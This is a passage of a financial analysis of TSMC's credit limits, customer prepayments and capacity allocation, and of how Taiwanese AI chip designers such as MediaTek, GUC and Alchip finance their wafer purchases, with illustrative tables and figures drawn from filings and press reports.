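### Guarantees, letters of credit and credit insurance

A customer over its limit may be able to avoid paying cash by getting a financially stronger company to guarantee its debt. The guarantee lowers one of the risk terms in the formula.

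With a guarantee, a parent company or the client that commissioned the chip promises to pay if the customer doesn't. TSMC would then lose money only if both failed to pay. If a hyperscaler with a 0.5% risk of default guaranteed the debts of the customer with a 10% risk, TSMC could use the hyperscaler's risk in the formula and raise the customer's limit from $100 million to $2 billion. The hyperscaler might refuse, since avoiding this kind of liability is one reason to have a designer order the chips. According to STAR Market Daily, how much Taiwan's designers can buy depends partly on whether end clients share responsibility for payment.

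A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents the agreed documents, such as proof of shipment. Under a standby letter, the bank pays only if the customer doesn't. The customer pays the bank a fee, which may be far less than the interest on a loan. For example, at a fee of 1.5% a year, a standby letter for the $250 million excess would cost about $0.9 million over three months, while borrowing the same amount at 5% would cost $3.1 million. But the bank takes on the risk that the customer will default, so it normally counts the letter against the amount it is willing to lend that customer. A designer that has already borrowed heavily may have to deposit cash with the bank to get a letter, in which case it saves very little.

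The seller can also buy credit insurance. If a policy covered 90% of any loss, the share TSMC lost in a default would fall from 60% to 6%, and the formula would allow ten times as much credit. But the insurer sets its own limit for each customer and can usually lower it for future shipments if the customer's finances get worse. Insurers may also hesitate to cover a debt of a billion dollars or more owed by a single company.

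TSMC doesn't seem to rely much on any of these. Most of its receivables have no collateral or guarantee behind them, and the accounts don't mention credit insurance. The press reports mention only cash, although TSMC may accept other security in private negotiations.

Cash paid at the time of the order protects TSMC even if a customer cancels while its wafers are still in production. A typical letter of credit or insurance policy protects the seller only after it has shipped the goods. If the customer cancels before then, TSMC is left with half-finished chips and may have no shipping documents to present and no unpaid bill to claim for.

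## Paying in advance for capacity, and checking that orders are real

Some TSMC customers prepay to reserve capacity. These prepayments are separate from over-limit cash, which a customer reportedly has to pay for the part of an order above its credit limit. Over-limit cash depends on the customer's finances. A prepayment secures a place in a full factory, so TSMC could ask for one even from a customer that owes it nothing and has billions in the bank. A financially weak company ordering from an older factory with spare capacity might have to pay cash for its wafers but would not need to reserve them.

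A fast-growing designer of AI chips could face both demands. Suppose it pays TSMC $100 million in 2026 to reserve wafers for 2028, and in 2027 its orders exceed its credit limit by $50 million. Unless TSMC lets it use the deposit early, it would have to pay another $50 million in cash while TSMC still holds the $100 million.

### How TSMC records prepayments

TSMC calls these payments "temporary receipts from customers" and records them as a liability, because it expects to return or credit the money. When the customer in the example pays its $100 million, TSMC's cash and its liabilities both rise by that amount, and its revenue doesn't change. TSMC records revenue later, when it delivers the wafers and bills for them as usual. Once the terms of the agreement have been met, TSMC and the customer agree on whether TSMC will refund the $100 million or cancel $100 million of the customer's unpaid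 bills.

A customer that keeps to the agreement therefore gets all its money back, but it can't use that money in the meantime. If it borrowed the $100 million at 5% for two years, it would pay about $10 million in interest.

TSMC doesn't disclose what happens if a customer cancels or buys less than it promised. Settlement depends on the customer meeting the terms, so one that breaks them presumably loses some or all of its claim to the advance payment, and whatever TSMC kept would become income. In a shortage, TSMC could be lenient because another customer would take the freed capacity. It would have more reason to keep the money in a slump, when more customers would want to cancel.

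### The NT$234 billion that customers have paid

东方财富网 reported that the prepayments stood at NT$234.23 billion at the end of June 2026, which matches TSMC's accounts. The dollar figures below use the exchange rates implied by the value of TSMC's US dollar bonds in those accounts.

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due for settlement within a year, NT$ billion | 156.0 | 146.6 | 141.9 |
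| Due later, NT$ billion | 65.9 | 43.3 | 92.4 |
| Total, NT$ billion | 221.9 | 189.9 | 234.2 |
| Total, US$ billion | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

TSMC makes nearly all its sales in US dollars, so customers probably prepay in US dollars too. The US dollar bought about 9% more Taiwan dollars in June 2026 than a year earlier, enough to account for the whole increase in prepayments over the year. In US dollars, the prepayments fell slightly. They also fell from 24% of a quarter's revenue to 18%, so up to the middle of 2026 TSMC was not collecting larger deposits relative to its sales. The June balance predates any terms that TSMC introduced in the autumn.

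In the first half of 2026, prepayments due for settlement over a year ahead more than doubled, so customers were paying for capacity further in the future.

Customers also seem to have paid in much more than the NT$44 billion rise in the total. TSMC's cash flow statement shows an inflow of NT$102.5 billion from other long-term liabilities, which include the longer-dated prepayments, compared with an outflow of NT$7.8 billion a year earlier. The category covers other items as well, but TSMC most likely took in a large round of new deposits while refunding or crediting tens of billions in old ones.

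### Why a company with so much cash wants deposits

TSMC doesn't need the money. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Nine Months Ended September 30, 2025* (2025) lists its cash in September 2024 as NT$1.89 trillion. That grew to NT$3.13 trillion in June 2026 and, according to 张's transcript of the October results call, NT$3.6 trillion by the end of September. Chuang's *The cost of over-concentration* (2026) reported that Taiwanese banks were offering TSMC higher interest on deposits than it paid on its loans, so it could have profited by borrowing more.

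TSMC earned about 3% a year on its cash in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the prepayments would earn roughly NT$7.5 billion a year, less than TSMC's average daily operating profit in the second quarter. The prepayments themselves would cover only about six weeks of its 2026 investment budget. *台積電營收開獎！9月營收5,118億、年增逾54% 超越Q3財測高標* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC raised that budget in July and that 70% to 80% of it goes to advanced manufacturing.

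Deposits could protect TSMC against default, because it could try to set a failed customer's deposit against unpaid bills and half-finished wafers. At the end of June, prepayments equaled 54% of everything customers owed. But most of TSMC's receivables are unsecured, so either it doesn't count the deposits as collateral or the customers that prepay are not the ones that owe the most. Protection against default also doesn't explain why customers would pay years before they owe anything for the wafers.

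The timing makes more sense if TSMC is using the payments to test customers' commitment. TSMC has to decide on a factory years before it sells the first wafer, and customers can forecast their demand without committing any money. A customer that has to put down money in 2026 for wafers in 2028 has a reason to ask only for what it expects to use.

Customers agree to pay in advance because TSMC has bargaining power over them. A customer that left would have to redesign its chip. It would also have to repeat its tests on the production line and its preparations for mass production, according to a foundry industry employee quoted in *日赚17亿，台积电还担心钱不够花* (金, 2026). TSMC could also use that power to charge more, and it has raised prices in successive years. But Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC would not respond to tight supply with sudden, sharp price increases, according to *台積電又被抓出來講！魏哲家揭AI晶片荒真相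 4大瓶頸「到處都是」* (高, 2026).

If TSMC charges less than its most desperate customers would pay, customers will ask for more wafers than it can make. Requiring deposits lets it choose among them without changing the price. Commitment is therefore the most convincing of the three motives, and TSMC's bargaining power is what allows it to demand that commitment. Protection against default is probably a useful side effect, although it may matter more for the weakest customers.

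### Why customers order more than they need

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang modeled how buyers order when they expect a shortage. Several retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer can produce. If the orders exceed the output, the manufacturer divides it among the retailers in proportion to their orders. Lee and his coauthors proved that under this rule each retailer orders at least as much as it would with unlimited supply, and under fairly general conditions more. They called this the rationing game, and counted it among four reasons why orders vary more than sales to final customers.

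Suppose two chip companies each need 60 units from a foundry that can make 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 120 instead, it has placed two thirds of all orders and could claim 67 units, 7 more than it needs. The honest company gets 33, or 40 if the foundry passes on the 7 left over.

An order of 90 would have been enough, because 90 is 60% of the 150 units ordered in total. But the other company can inflate its order too. To secure its full 60 units, each company has to order one and a half times as much as its rival, so the orders could climb from 60 to 90, then 135, then more than 200, and keep rising as long as extra orders are free.

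If both companies stop at 120, each gets 50 units, the same as it would have got by ordering honestly. But the foundry now has orders for 240 units when its customers need 120. If it builds enough factories to fill those orders, half of its capacity will be idle.

Sellers can remove the temptation to over-order by allocating according to past purchases, since customers then gain nothing by ordering more. The press reported in March that TSMC was giving priority to long-standing customers, which would fit this approach. But the approach favors companies that were large last year over new, fast-growing ones, which in AI may have the most urgent need.

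### What a deposit changes

Suppose each unit a company can use earns it $10 in profit, and the foundry asks for a $6 deposit on each unit ordered. The table shows one company's profit if its rival orders 60 units, under different rules about who keeps the deposit. All the figures are illustrative.

| Order | Units bought | Profit with no deposit | Profit if it loses the deposit on every unit it doesn't buy | Profit if it loses the deposit only on units it refuses |
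|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | $500 | $440 | $500 |
| 90 | 60 | $600 | $420 | $600 |
| 120 | 60 | $600 | $240 | $560 |

With no deposit, inflating the order earns the company an extra $100. If the company forfeits a deposit on every unit it doesn't buy, an honest order is better for it than an order of 90 or 120. It would still gain slightly by ordering about 66, but it would no longer double its order.

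Few customers would accept that rule, because the honest company also loses $60 on 10 units that the foundry never made for it. A foundry would more plausibly return the deposit on anything it couldn't deliver and keep it only when the customer refused finished wafers. The company could then order 90, get exactly the 60 it needs, and lose nothing.

A deposit that covers only refused wafers discourages excess orders when the shortage might end. If the foundry had enough capacity for everyone, the company that ordered 90 would be offered all 90, have no use for 30 of them, and lose $180 by refusing those. Ordering 90 gains $100 if the shortage lasts and costs $180 if it doesn't, so it pays only if the company thinks the shortage has less than about a 36% chance of ending. Such deposits therefore restrain orders least when everyone is certain that supply will stay tight. TSMC expects 2027 to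 be tighter than 2026, so a deposit on wafers for 2027 would have less effect than one on wafers for 2029.

During the last big chip shortage, in 2021 and 2022, foundries such as UMC and GlobalFoundries took advance payments from customers that wanted guaranteed supply for several years. When demand for phones and computers fell, many chip buyers still ended up with far too much stock.

Even a fully refundable deposit makes a larger order more expensive to finance, because the customer has to raise money for every unit it orders. This hardly matters to a company as rich as Nvidia, but it may matter a great deal to a small designer with a bank loan. TSMC could therefore end up selecting customers for their access to cash as well as their real need. If only rich customers can inflate their orders cheaply, a deposit may even leave small customers who order just what they need with less capacity.

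### Asking the customers' customers

TSMC also checks demand itself. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei on the January 2026 results call, when TSMC planned to invest US$52 billion to US$56 billion that year. Asked whether AI demand was real, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it," and said investing carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to their customers, the cloud companies.

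One cloud company told Wei that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. It asked him to concentrate on making more chips, because chips were the bottleneck. TSMC still looked into who was supplying the turbines and power plants, and into the supply of server racks and cooling systems. Wei said he had found no problem so far.

By October, TSMC's teams had also visited data center sites in the United States. According to 张's transcript, Wei said on that month's call that the teams' feedback was good and that the cloud companies were well prepared.

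Interviews are the weakest of these checks, because a cloud company that wants more chips has an incentive to tell its supplier that demand is strong, and it pays nothing if TSMC builds too much. The answer TSMC got in January, that it should ignore the other bottlenecks and make more chips, is what a customer in a shortage would say whether or not its forecasts were sound.

Buildings and power lines are harder to exaggerate. Checking them can also reveal that two chip companies are counting on the same orders. If a site has 200 megawatts of power and each AI processor needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run 100,000 processors. If two chip companies each tell TSMC that they expect to sell 80,000 processors there, the site will lack power for at least 60,000 of the 160,000. TSMC could not discover this by questioning the companies separately, since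 each may sincerely expect to win the business.

Wei doubts that the checks are reliable. At the June shareholder meeting, he said that TSMC trusted its customers but still verified what they said, and also asked those customers' own customers. 高 reports that Wei then joked about whether this was sure to work: "才怪!" (roughly, "as if!"). Wei said AI demand was changing too fast for anyone to predict it with complete accuracy.

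His joke and his optimism in October are compatible. The teams in the United States could confirm that a data center was being built and would have electricity, but not whether its owner would still want as many chips in three years or have the money to pay for them. Neoclouds depend on continued borrowing, so their plans could change long after TSMC's checks.

### The ban on reselling capacity

According to 东方财富网, TSMC does not in principle let customers sublet or auction their capacity, though a few can cooperate through mask licensing. This presumably means one company lets another have chips made from its photomasks.

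In the example of the two chip companies, the one that ordered 120 units could claim 67 but had no use for 7 of them. If it could sell the spare units to its rival at a profit, it would have a reason to claim as many as possible, and so would companies that needed no chips at all. Resale is tempting when the supplier charges much less than desperate buyers would pay, so a supplier that holds its prices down in a shortage has good reason to forbid it.

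The rule also protects TSMC's other checks. If customers could trade places in the queue, TSMC might assess the finances and data center plans of one company and then make chips for another. TSMC would also find it harder to comply with export controls.

A drawback of the ban is that a customer whose plans change can't pass its place directly to a company that needs it more. TSMC has to take back the capacity and reallocate it. The ban also doesn't stop a customer from stockpiling finished chips. It therefore restrains Nvidia less than a designer making a custom chip for one client, because Nvidia has many buyers for surplus processors.

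### The cost of building factories too early

TSMC is cautious because much of its cost is fixed. In the first half of 2026, depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and machines over their working lives, made up 42% of its cost of goods sold. TSMC incurs this cost whether or not the machines are running. A company that mostly buys materials and hires labor can cut its costs when sales fall, but a foundry with an empty factory saves only on chemicals, power and some staff. Even a busy factory lowers profitability early in its life. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter, which 金 attributes partly to the new 2-nanometer lines, whose depreciation is high and whose share of working chips is still rising.

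Stratechery warns that too much capacity could turn TSMC's large margins into large losses. At TSMC's 2026 margins, that would take an extreme mistake. If it wasted a whole year's budget of US$62 billion and wrote it off over five years, its profit would fall by about US$12 billion a year, compared with operating profit that was running at about US$96 billion a year in the second quarter. But such a mistake would come to light in a slump, when TSMC would also be selling fewer wafers and might have to cut its prices.

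Building too little is also costly, though mostly for companies other than TSMC. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off, and Stratechery blames this for the later shortage. It argues that TSMC passed the risk on to the cloud companies, which lost revenue because they couldn't get enough chips, and that only competition from Samsung or Intel would persuade TSMC to invest more. TSMC has become more willing to invest since that article. It raised its budget by US$8 billion in July, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 is US$75 billion, according to 张. Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC was not holding back capacity out of fear of a bubble.

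The timing of these investments limits what site visits can prove. Wei said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build, and that spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity arriving in 2028 and 2029. A data center under construction in October 2026 will mostly use chips from existing factories, so it is much weaker evidence of demand for the factories TSMC is paying for now.

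Long-dated prepayments are better evidence on that point, because customers have already paid toward their plans for later years. But only about US$2.9 billion of the prepayments was due for settlement more than a year after June 2026, less than 5% of what TSMC planned to invest in 2026 alone. If demand in 2028 falls short, TSMC will bear most of the loss on its new factories.

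## Why custom chip designers need so much cash

An ASIC designer usually pays for its client's chips months before the client pays for them. The money it needs to cover those months is its working capital gap. The gap exists even when TSMC grants ordinary credit, and paying cash for orders above the credit limit widens it because the designer makes some payments earlier.

### How the gap adds up

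Suppose a designer buys $600 million of wafers a year, or $50 million a month. TSMC takes four months to make the wafers, and the designer pays one month after TSMC finishes them. Packaging, testing and delivery take three months, and the designer's client then takes two months to pay. The designer therefore collects five months after TSMC finishes the wafers, or four months after paying for them. At any time it has paid for four months of wafers that its client hasn't yet paid for, so it needs $200 million for as long as orders continue at this rate.

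If the designer had to pay for all its wafers at the start of production, it would wait nine months for its money and need $450 million. The reported terms require cash only for the part of an order above the credit limit, so most designers would pay for only some of their wafers at the start. The middle row of the table shows a designer that pays for 40% of its wafers at the start and has normal credit for the rest. All the figures are illustrative.

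| When the designer pays TSMC | Cash tied up | Interest at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month after the wafers are finished | $200 million | $12 million |
| 40% at the start of production, the rest as above | $300 million | $18 million |
| Everything at the start of production | $450 million | $27 million |

If this designer sells the finished chips for $1 billion a year and makes an operating profit of 15%, it earns $150 million before interest. Interest would take 8% of that profit on normal terms and 18% if the designer paid for everything at the start. It could afford either, but raising $450 million, or three years of operating profit, would be harder.

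Growth increases the need for cash. If orders doubled, the designer would need another $200 million even on normal terms, more than it had earned in the previous year. It may also have to pay other suppliers for memory, packaging and substrates (the small circuit boards that chips sit on) before its client pays.

### MediaTek's profits and its inventory

MediaTek is by far the largest of the three Taiwanese designers. It started shipping its first AI accelerator in September 2026 and expects the chip to bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $16 billion in 2027, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026). The brokerage KGI identifies the chip as a version of the TPU, Google's own AI processor, in *雙贏合作* (2026).

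The table combines figures from MediaTek's *2026-Q1 Investor Conference* (2026), KGI's note, and Sean (2026) in the newsletter *Shipped Chips*, which quotes the company's third-quarter release.

| NT$ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 149.2 | 152.2 | 168.1 |
| Net income | 24.4 | 24.6 | 28.2 |
| Cash from operations | −17.7 | 24.3 | −4.3 |

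MediaTek made a profit of about NT$77 billion in nine months, but its operations brought in only about NT$2 billion in cash. In 2025, its operations brought in NT$163 billion, far more than that year's profit.

Much of the missing cash went into inventory, which rose from NT$67 billion at the end of 2025 to NT$154 billion at the end of September. That was enough to last 127 days, compared with 68 a year earlier. Sean writes that the first accelerator was still mostly in stock. That stock probably explains much, but not all, of the increase. If the chips cost MediaTek 60% of their selling price, the stock for $2.5 billion of sales would be worth about NT$48 billion, a little over half of the rise. The rest could be accelerators for early 2027, or chips for phones and other devices.

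KGI's forecasts from 1 September suggest the strain will continue. It expected MediaTek's cash conversion cycle, the average wait between paying suppliers and collecting from customers, to rise from 60 days in 2025 to 126 in 2026. The 2026 figure is somewhat inflated, because KGI compares year-end inventory and unpaid bills with sales for the whole year, and it expected sales to surge in the fourth quarter. Using fourth-quarter sales alone, the forecast would be about 90 days, still 50% longer than in 2025.

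KGI expected working capital to absorb NT$113 billion in 2026, about as much as MediaTek's profit for the year, and NT$363 billion (about US$11 billion) in 2028. The 2028 figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that MediaTek will supply half of Google's TPUs and sell US$50 billion of AI chips that year. Ansari (2026), in *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness*, gives a slightly lower average of analysts' forecasts for those sales, NT$1.4 trillion (about US$44 billion).

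MediaTek does not seem to be short of money. It had NT$278 billion (about US$8.8 billion) in cash and current financial assets at the end of September. Without its August bond it would have had roughly NT$155 billion, still about as much as its inventory. Its short-term loans in March were NT$16 billion, compared with equity of NT$398 billion. KGI expected it to pay NT$86 billion in dividends in 2026, and a company struggling to pay for wafers would probably cut its dividend first.

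MediaTek's margins are also healthy, with a gross margin of 46.3% and an operating margin of 16.1% in the third quarter. Quartr's *MediaTek Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists a forecast gross margin of about 45% for the fourth quarter and an operating margin above 20% in 2027. Operating margin can rise while gross margin falls because a $16 billion program spreads the company's large research budget over many more sales.

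### Who bought MediaTek's bonds, and why

MediaTek priced $3.9 billion of convertible bonds on 31 August and announced the sale in a stock exchange filing that evening, according to Newtalk's *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停* (2026). Nvidia said the same day that it had invested $3.5 billion, according to Rooprai's *Nvidia invests $3.5 billion in MediaTek convertible bonds* (2026). That is almost 90% of the total. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also took part in the offering, which Focus Taiwan described as a record in *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering* (2026). Alphabet can't have invested more than $400 million, the amount left after Nvidia's investment.

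The purpose of the money is less clear. A month earlier, MediaTek's board had approved a discretionary financing budget of $5 billion. Chief executive Rick Tsai called it a "flexible framework" for long-term growth and data center opportunities, according to Wen-Yee Lee's *MediaTek plans $5 billion financing for AI data-center chips*. KGI expected the proceeds to go mainly toward securing supplies, especially substrates, ahead of mass production of Google's chips in 2027 to 2029. TelecomLead wrote that the bond would help MediaTek secure manufacturing capacity and critical components.

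Tsai's statement doesn't mention TSMC's credit terms. AI前线's *AI服务器临交付暴涨45%，台积电收紧账期要现款* (2026) presents the bond as a sign of the pressure that TSMC's demands put on chip designers. But MediaTek priced the bond 11 weeks before the *Commercial Times* report, so those demands could explain it only if TSMC was already applying the terms in the summer, which is possible. A simpler explanation is that a company about to add $16 billion a year in sales of expensive chips would need more working capital whatever terms TSMC set.

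Paying for wafers at the start of production could more than double the cash MediaTek needs for them. If wafers cost 40% of the $16 billion in sales, MediaTek would buy about $530 million of them a month in 2027. With the timing in the first example, it would need $2.1 billion on ordinary credit and $4.8 billion if it paid at the start of production. The bond would easily cover the $2.1 billion, but MediaTek would have to use some of its other cash to reach $4.8 billion.

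Nvidia's reasons for investing are partly commercial. Announcing the partnership, NVIDIA (2026) said MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion, a platform for connecting other companies' custom processors to Nvidia's racks. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's processors with its own might then still buy Nvidia's networking. The two companies also develop PC chips together.

Rooprai noted that the purchase could add to concern about circular financing. It fits that description only loosely, because MediaTek will spend most of the money with TSMC and component makers, and its first accelerator competes with Nvidia's products. Some of the money could return to Nvidia if later designs use NVLink Fusion, since the platform includes Nvidia chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon packaged with the custom processor.

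### What shareholders give up

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. MediaTek's bonds run for five years and pay no interest, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026). Holders can convert at NT$4,513.75 a share, 15% above the price on the day of the sale. If they all convert, the new shares will make up 1.67% of the company.

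An ordinary bond at 5% would have cost MediaTek $195 million a year in interest. With the convertible bond, shareholders instead give up part of any large rise in the share price. If the shares reached KGI's target price of NT$6,600 and the bondholders converted, MediaTek would hand over shares worth about $5.7 billion for the $3.9 billion it borrowed, assuming no change in the exchange rate. If the shares stay below the conversion price, MediaTek has to repay the $3.9 billion in 2031.

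The bonds are unsecured, so unlike a secured bank loan they wouldn't normally rank ahead of TSMC's unpaid bills in a bankruptcy.

In an overseas share sale, a company issues new shares to foreign investors, often as depositary shares that trade outside its home market. The company never has to repay the money, but the dilution is certain and permanent. If a designer worth $5 billion sold $500 million of new shares at a 10% discount, its existing owners would then own 90% of the company. The discount alone would cost them about $50 million.

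A syndicated loan is shared by several banks because it is too large or risky for one of them. The owners keep all their shares, but the company pays interest, and the banks usually set conditions such as a limit on total debt. The company must still repay the loan if the client cancels its chip.

Companies can combine these methods. WT Microelectronics (2026), a Taiwanese distributor of electronic components, priced $435 million of depositary shares and $500 million of zero-interest convertible bonds on 1 September. It said the money would buy materials sold in foreign currencies and that some of the share proceeds would repay bank loans. Chip designers have much the same reason to raise dollars abroad, since TSMC makes nearly all its sales in dollars.

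### GUC and Alchip

GUC and Alchip have also been raising funds, according to 东方财富网, which reports that the leading Taiwanese designers have used convertible bonds, overseas share sales and syndicated loans. It doesn't give amounts or say which company used which. AI前线 places the fundraising in the third quarter, but gives a figure only for MediaTek. These accounts support the claim that the two smaller firms needed money, but don't show what the firms told investors it was for.

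TSMC's accounts give a better idea of GUC's needs. GUC owed TSMC NT$3.64 billion at the end of June, probably about a month of purchases. At that rate, a four-month gap would tie up NT$14.6 billion, or about US$460 million, compared with NT$4.2 billion a year earlier. The estimate is rough because GUC may have bought unusually many wafers that month, and some of its clients may pay faster than the one in the example.

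The orders should keep growing. TechSpot reports that institutional investors expect Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt 200 and Horizon, and Tesla's AI5 to add to GUC's revenue in 2027, and work on Amazon's Graviton to follow in 2028. Several of these are general-purpose server processors rather than AI accelerators, but GUC would still have to finance any wafers it orders for them. Having several large clients protects it somewhat if one cancels.

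TSMC owns 35% of GUC, so about a third of any extra interest GUC pays comes out of TSMC's share of GUC's profit. If GUC issued new shares equal to 5% of its existing ones and TSMC bought none, TSMC's stake would fall to about 33%. If GUC failed, TSMC would lose money as both a creditor and an owner. But in June GUC owed less than 1% of everything customers owed TSMC, so TSMC could be lenient without taking much risk. TSMC says related companies get much the same payment terms as others, which suggests that it isn't lenient, at least formally.

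Alchip's next large project, for a new US customer, shows how early a chip designer can have to pay its suppliers. According to TechSpot, Alchip expects the project to start generating revenue in the second quarter of 2027 and to bring in about $1 billion that year. Spread over nine months, that is about $111 million a month. If wafers made up 60% of the price, Alchip would need to buy about $67 million of them a month.

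With the timing in the first example, TSMC would have had to start wafers in September 2026 for delivery in April, and would finish them in January. Alchip would first pay in February and receive its first payment from the client in June, after spending $267 million. If Alchip had to pay at the start of production, its payments would have begun in September 2026 and totaled $600 million by June. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a designer might raise money in the autumn for a project that brings in no money until the following summer.

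### Compared with Nvidia and Broadcom

Nvidia orders far more from TSMC than any of the Taiwanese designers, so its working capital gap may be larger in dollars, but it can also raise far more money. It planned a $25 billion bond sale in June, its first in five years, when it had $13.24 billion in cash and cash equivalents, according to The Star's *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026). The cash figure excludes securities that Nvidia could sell. The $3.5 billion Nvidia invested in MediaTek was most of MediaTek's largest overseas bond but only 14% of what Nvidia planned to borrow.

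Nvidia also has more control over when customers pay, and it can sell its chips to someone else if a buyer drops out. A designer can't sell chips made for one hyperscaler to anyone else, so a bank will lend less against them.

Broadcom is a fairer comparison because it also makes custom chips for hyperscalers. It may wait just as long to be paid for each chip, but it reported free cash flow (the cash left after running and investing in the business) of about $27 billion for fiscal 2025, about seven times the size of MediaTek's bond. If Broadcom's wafer bills rose by several billion dollars, it could pay them without raising money from investors.

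The claim that the terms strain Taiwan's designers most is therefore convincing for GUC and Alchip, whose orders are growing fast and which have much less money to fall back on. It is less convincing for MediaTek, which has plenty of cash for now and could raise $3.9 billion without paying interest, though 2028 could be difficult if sales grow as KGI expects. 东方财富网 reports more generally that how much a designer's balance sheet lets it buy is becoming a bottleneck for expansion.

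Startups that design their own AI chips may be worse off than any of these firms, since many have no profits and few banks will lend to them. They attract less attention because their orders are small. Some order through a firm like GUC or Alchip, which can ask them to pay in advance.

### How clients could share the burden

Hyperscalers that commission custom chips could solve most of the problem if they wanted to. The table uses the earlier example of a designer that buys $600 million of wafers a year on normal credit.

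| Arrangement | Designer's cash tied up | What the client takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays two months after delivery | $200 million | Nothing before delivery |
| Client pays on delivery | $100 million | Earlier payment |
| Client advances half the wafer cost when TSMC's bill is due | $100 million | Loss of the advance if the designer fails |
| Client guarantees the designer's debt to TSMC | $200 million | TSMC's bill if the designer can't pay |
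| Client buys the wafers itself | None for wafers | The whole bill, and the loss if the wafers are faulty |

With a guarantee, TSMC might keep granting credit when the designer would otherwise have to pay at the start of production. The designer then wouldn't have to find another $250 million, though the wait would be just as long.

Financing costs can fall if the hyperscaler provides some of the cash. If it can borrow at 4% and the designer at 6%, moving the $200 million to the hyperscaler saves $4 million a year, which the two could split through a lower chip price. The hyperscaler also has a strong reason to help, because a data center that opens late when a designer can't pay for wafers would cost it far more than the interest.

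But hyperscalers have reasons not to pay in advance or buy the wafers themselves. Paying in advance makes them creditors of a much smaller company, and buying the wafers means taking on work they hired the designer to do. They also have large funding gaps, according to China Merchants Securities research cited by 东方财富网, although they can borrow much more easily than neoclouds.

The designer may not want its client to buy the wafers either. If it charges a 10% markup on them, it earns $60 million a year from the example's orders, five times the $12 million in interest. It would normally prefer to raise the cash and keep the markup. It would let the client buy the wafers only if it couldn't raise the cash or thought the risk of a cancellation was too high.

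If KGI is right that the first accelerator is Google's, Alphabet's purchase of MediaTek bonds is in effect an interest-free loan of up to $400 million from a client to its chip designer. In the title of a 台灣大紀元 article, *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*, a Google executive describes the purchase as an opportunity to invest in an excellent company. That sounds more like an ordinary investment than an arrangement to pay for wafers, and the amount is small compared with the $2.5 billion of chips MediaTek expects to sell in one quarter.

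By contrast, another American designer, Marvell, gave its customer Google warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 58.97 million Marvell shares. According to TrendForce, most of them become available in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell earns from custom products. The full schedule would require $120 billion of sales by fiscal 2033. The warrants reward Google for buying chips but do little to help Marvell pay for wafers before it delivers the chips. A client with this much bargaining power may also expect its designer to find the working capital.

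Advance payments have become more common elsewhere in the industry. AI前线, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Nvidia had begun to require some cloud companies it supports to collect advance payments from their customers. This makes it seem less unusual for GUC or Alchip to ask hyperscalers to prepay. But the cloud companies' customers rent computing power and don't commission chips, so the report doesn't show that hyperscalers are prepaying either firm.

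### Higher wafer prices in 2027

Designers will probably also have to finance more expensive wafers. Taiwanese design firms have started to receive notices of 2027 price rises ranging from 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot. The research firm TrendForce forecasts rises of 5% to 20% across foundries, not just at TSMC, with the sharpest for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size. AI chips use 12-inch wafers, whose price rises will vary by manufacturing generation, so AI chip designers may face rises of less than 20%.

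In the first example, a 10% rise would lift the designer's working capital gap from $200 million to $220 million on normal credit, and from $450 million to $495 million if it paid at the start. A 20% rise would lift them to $240 million and $540 million. The designer would also reach its credit limit with fewer wafers, so it might have to pay cash for more of each order.

If the designer couldn't pass on a 10% price rise, it would lose $60 million a year, compared with $12 million in interest on the original gap. TechSpot says design firms' gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points. A 10% rise would have that effect at a firm that spends 40% to 50% of its revenue on wafers, as would a 20% rise at a firm that spends 20% to 25%.

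Chip designers are trying to agree on new prices with their own customers before April, because the higher costs should reach shipments in March or April. An agreement would protect a designer's profit, but the designer would still pay TSMC the higher price months before collecting the difference from its customer.

Some firms said, however, that customers resist paying more for their cheaper chips. These firms are prepared to drop certain products and use the wafers for more valuable ones, such as advanced ASICs. This should improve their margins but could also increase their need for cash. MediaTek waited about 60 days for its money in 2025, when it sold mostly phone and consumer chips. Its wait has grown as it has built up stock for a single large AI client.

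## Borrowed money and circular financing behind AI chip orders

Taiwan's chip designers work mainly for hyperscalers, which can pay their bills. In late 2026 investors worried more about neoclouds, which buy Nvidia's processors largely with borrowed money, and about Nvidia, which helps them borrow. 东方财富网 linked TSMC's reported terms to these worries, but neoclouds don't buy from TSMC. Its credit limits could affect their purchases only through Nvidia, which is one of the customers least likely to reach a limit.

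### What makes financing circular

Financing is circular when a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The term is useful only if it excludes ordinary funding, because most large purchases involve somebody else's money. The cases in the table come mainly from Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in July (Nvidia, 2026) and from *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026).

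| Funding | Real case | Who loses if the funded company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary borrowing | Nvidia raised $24.9 billion from bond investors in the six months to July | The bondholders |
| Ordinary supplier credit | Nvidia's customers owed it $63.1 billion for products at the end of July | Nvidia, up to the unpaid bills |
| Plain equity investment | Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC and buys no chips | The fund, up to the value of its shares |
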